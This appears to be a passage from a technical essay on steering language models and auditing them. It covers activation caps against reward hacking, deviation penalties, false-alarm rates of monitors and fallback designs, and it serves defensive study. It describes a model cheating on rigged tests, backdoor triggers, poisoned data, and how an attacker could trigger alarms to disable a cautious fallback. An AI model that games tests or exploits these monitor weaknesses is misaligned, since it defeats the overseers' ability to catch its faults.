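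In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) used caps to stop Qwen3.5-27B from cheating on programming tasks with deliberately wrong tests, which an honest solution could not pass. To find v, they compared the model's activations while it reasoned about cheating with those while it declined to cheat. Without a cap, the model cheated in 27% of runs and solved 75% of the ordinary versions of the tasks. Five caps of increasing strictness reduced cheating to between 10% and 0%, and the model still solved 72% to 77% of the ordinary tasks. With caps along directions found by training, it solved only 63% to 70% of them.

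Each of these figures comes from only 60 runs. By the 3/n rule, seeing no cheating in 60 runs is consistent with a true rate of up to 5%, and a moderate loss of ability could also have gone unnoticed. Adding a fixed vector at every token worked as well as capping, though capping has the advantage of changing the activations less. Meek and colleagues' experiment didn't include a steering controller, so the results don't show how well a cap contains a faulty one.

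A cap can itself misgeneralize. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), which introduced the method, set a minimum instead of a maximum to keep models from drifting out of their usual assistant character, and based the limit on 912,000 sampled answers. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, found that the normal state of one of those models, Qwen3-32B, was below its English limit in all 30 other languages they compared, and generally furthest below in languages with little text online. The English cap would therefore alter ordinary answers in all of them, so operators need to set and test a limit for each language.

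A deviation penalty discourages large departures from the unsteered model without forbidding them. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, search for a steering vector u_t for each token position t of an answer by maximizing

average reward − λ · ½ Σ_t u_tᵀ F_t u_t

The matrix F_t measures how sensitive the target's predictions are to each direction of steering, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For small vectors, the penalty on each token approximates the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered predictions. The penalty is therefore larger for a short vector that changes the predictions a lot than for a long one that barely changes them.

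On 100 prompts with a 1.2-billion-parameter model, the penalty cut the measured divergence from 162 to 48, and the reward rose slightly. A simpler penalty on the vectors' length cut the divergence to 0.9, but the reward fell below that of the best of 256 unsteered answers. The same reward model guided the search and scored the result, so successfully exploiting that model would have looked like an improvement.

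The approximation can fail badly for large edits. Suppose steering adds 15 to the logit of a token, raising its probability from 0.01% to 99.7%. The true divergence is about 9.2, but the formula gives 0.011. An operator who wants an alarm for unusual edits should therefore calculate the actual divergence, which requires running the target with and without steering. A low total divergence doesn't prove that an edit is harmless, because changing one digit of a dose may change only one token.

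### Steering without a trained controller

Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, calculate edits from an explicit model of the target. They found that each layer behaves almost linearly near a typical activation, so a small deviation δz develops from layer k to the next as

δz_{k+1} ≈ A_k δz_k + u_k

where A_k is a matrix of the layer's derivatives and u_k is the edit. A standard method from control engineering, the linear quadratic regulator, finds edits that bring the activations close to a goal while staying small. The result is

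u_k = (β_k − v_k·z_k) K_k v_k

Here z_k is the current activation, v_k is the direction for a feature such as non-toxic text, β_k is the desired strength of that feature, and K_k is a matrix calculated in advance. The edit shrinks to zero as the feature reaches the desired strength.

This controller is much easier to audit than HyperSteer. K_k v_k never changes, so edits can move each layer's activations along only one line, and an auditor can test every one of these lines. Anyone with the target's weights, the settings and the example prompts can recalculate the whole controller. Tampered examples could still corrupt v_k, as with an ordinary steering vector. The method also needs a new set of contrasting examples for every feature.

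Skifstad and colleagues prove a bound on how far the activations can stray from their intended path. To use it, they had to estimate from sampled runs how sharply each layer departs from linearity, so the bound isn't a guarantee for new inputs. It also limits errors in the activations, not in the answers.

| Method | What it changed | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cap against cheating (Meek and colleagues, one setting) | Cheating fell from 27% to 3% | None found: ordinary tasks solved went from 75% to 77% |
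| Minimum on the assistant direction (*The Assistant Axis*) | Harmful answers to role-play jailbreaks fell by nearly 60% | None found on four ability benchmarks |
| Deviation penalty (Entesari and colleagues) | Divergence from the unsteered model fell from 162 to 48 | Reward rose from 9.31 to 9.60, but the method uses more memory |
| Model-based steering against toxicity (Skifstad and colleagues, Llama-3-8B) | Toxic answers fell from 5.1% to 0.1% | MMLU went from 66.0% to 67.1%, but the text became somewhat less natural |
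| Model-based steering for truthfulness (Skifstad and colleagues, Qwen-2.5-14B) | Combined score for truthful and informative answers rose from 53 to 76 | MMLU fell from 78.8% to 71.7% |

The last two rows show that the downside can depend on the goal as well as the method, so an operator should measure it separately for each use.

### The arithmetic of alarms

A detector that looks accurate can produce almost nothing but false alarms when faults are rare. Suppose a controller makes 1,000,000 edits a day, 10 of them faulty, and a detector catches 90% of the faulty edits and flags 1% of the sound ones:

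real alarms: 0.9 × 10 = 9

false alarms: 0.01 × 999,990 ≈ 10,000

Only about 1 alarm in 1,100 is real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to be about 1 in 111,000. By the 3/n rule, confirming that rate would take about 333,000 sound edits with no false alarms.

Test sets usually hide this problem because they contain a far higher proportion of faults than real use does. In *StepShield* (2026), a language model judging the actions of AI agents caught 95.4% of the bad cases and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the others. Since 8.1% of the cases were bad, 60% of its alarms were real. With 10 bad cases in a million, the same judge would raise about 5,900 false alarms for each real one. Even a false-positive rate of 1% may be optimistic for open-ended judgments. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna had to flag agents' decisions that their users ought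 to know about, and it wrongly flagged 28% to 88% of the other samples, depending on the benchmark.

At two minutes per alarm, 10,000 alarms a day would occupy about 42 full-time reviewers, who would also make mistakes. *SIR-Bench* (2026) estimates that experienced security analysts recognize 85–90% of real alerts and dismiss 70–80% of false ones. At those rates, the reviewers would confirm about 8 of the 9 real alarms, along with 2,000 to 3,000 false ones.

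Review capacity should therefore determine the detector's threshold, as *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) recommends. If the pharmacy can review 100 alarms a day, the detector can flag at most 0.01% of sound edits, and the auditor should check what share of faults it still catches at that setting. Alarms tend to cluster, so grouping them by conversation may save some work. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) reports alarms in 59% of episodes, compared with the 69% expected if alarms were independent and occurred at the intended rate.

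The same detector is much more useful if software acts on its alarms automatically. If every alarm replaces the edit with a fallback, 9 of the 10 faulty edits never reach a customer, and only 1% of the sound edits are lost. The harm from replacing an edit depends on the fallback. If the fallback is the pharmacy's unsteered assistant, it may leave out warnings, so an attacker who knew how to set off the alarm could switch off "be cautious". A saved "be cautious" vector that the pharmacy has already tested would be safer.

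Engineers use the same arrangement, called the Simplex architecture, for aircraft and robots. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its parts: a complex controller that nobody has fully verified, a simpler backup, a monitor, and logic that switches between the controllers. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) emphasizes that the backup only has to be safe and doesn't need the main controller's abilities.

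In the traditional design, the backup stays in control after a switch. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) instead retrains the main controller while the backup runs, and allows it to return. The better choice may depend on the fault. *Skip What You Can Predict* (2026) compares temporary and permanent fallbacks for a method that speeds up training by predicting how the weights will change. The trained model scored 70.6 on a mathematics benchmark with no fallback, 77.2 with a fallback that lasted one step at a time, and 75.4 with a permanent one. For a suspected backdoor, however, the fallback should last until someone has investigated, because the controller will look normal again as soon as the trigger is gone.

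The operator should log every edit, including those the detector passed, together with the instruction, the prompt and the controller's version. If each edit is a vector of 2,000 two-byte numbers, the vectors from a million edits a day take up only about 4 gigabytes. When reviewers confirm a fault, they can search the log for similar vectors and may find other faulty edits that the detector missed.

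### Does the monitor need an audit too?

A learned monitor, such as the detector of reward exploitation described earlier, can have the same faults as the controller it watches. If every learned monitor needs another learned monitor, the checking never ends.

Part of the answer is a monitor that can only switch to a tested fallback. If it misses a fault, the operator is no worse off than without a monitor, and a false alarm loses one steered answer. Such a monitor needs less scrutiny than a controller that can steer the target model in any direction. This argument fails if the operator drops other checks because the monitor is there.

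Simpler monitors are easier to inspect. A linear classifier on activations has a few thousand weights and measures movement along a single direction, so it has little capacity to encode a complicated rule. It can also perform well. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, a small classifier of activations caught far more information leaks than a general-purpose monitor that raised about as many false alarms. But poisoned training examples can still make a linear classifier learn the wrong direction.

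Training a second monitor on different data helps only if the two make different mistakes. Suppose two monitors each have the rates in the example above, their errors are independent, and an alarm requires both to flag the edit. Together they would flag about 8 of the 10 faulty edits and only 100 sound ones, few enough for people to review. If half of one monitor's false alarms also set off the other, 5,000 false alarms would remain. An operator can measure this overlap without labels, because faults are so rare that nearly every joint alarm is false. Checking whether the monitors miss the same faults is harder and requires planted test faults.

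Fixed rules can't learn a trigger, but they can still be wrong. Someone has to choose a cap's direction and limit, and the English limit shows that a choice based on data can fail elsewhere. Rules can also be too crude. In *StepShield*, a fixed-pattern monitor flagged 78% of harmless cases, about 14 times as many as the language model did.

People can notice faults that no rule or training set covers. But if staff checked 1,000 random edits a day, they would find one of the 10 daily faults only about once every 100 days. Sampling works much better for common faults such as needless hedging. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of food-assistance payments in the United States. When the AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions met their accuracy target by reviewing flagged cases alone, compared with 25 when staff also reviewed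 some unflagged cases.

The chain of monitors can stop at a check simple enough for people to verify directly. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) proved in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that checks during operation can keep a system safe even if nobody has verified its main controller or its backup. In one case study, neural networks flying groups of simulated F-16s sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the checks prevented collisions. This works because software can calculate whether aircraft will come too close to each other. The pharmacy could compare every dose in an answer with a table approved by a pharmacist and withhold any answer with a dose above the limit, whichever model caused the error. It could not check in this way whether an answer is suitably cautious, because software cannot calculate that.
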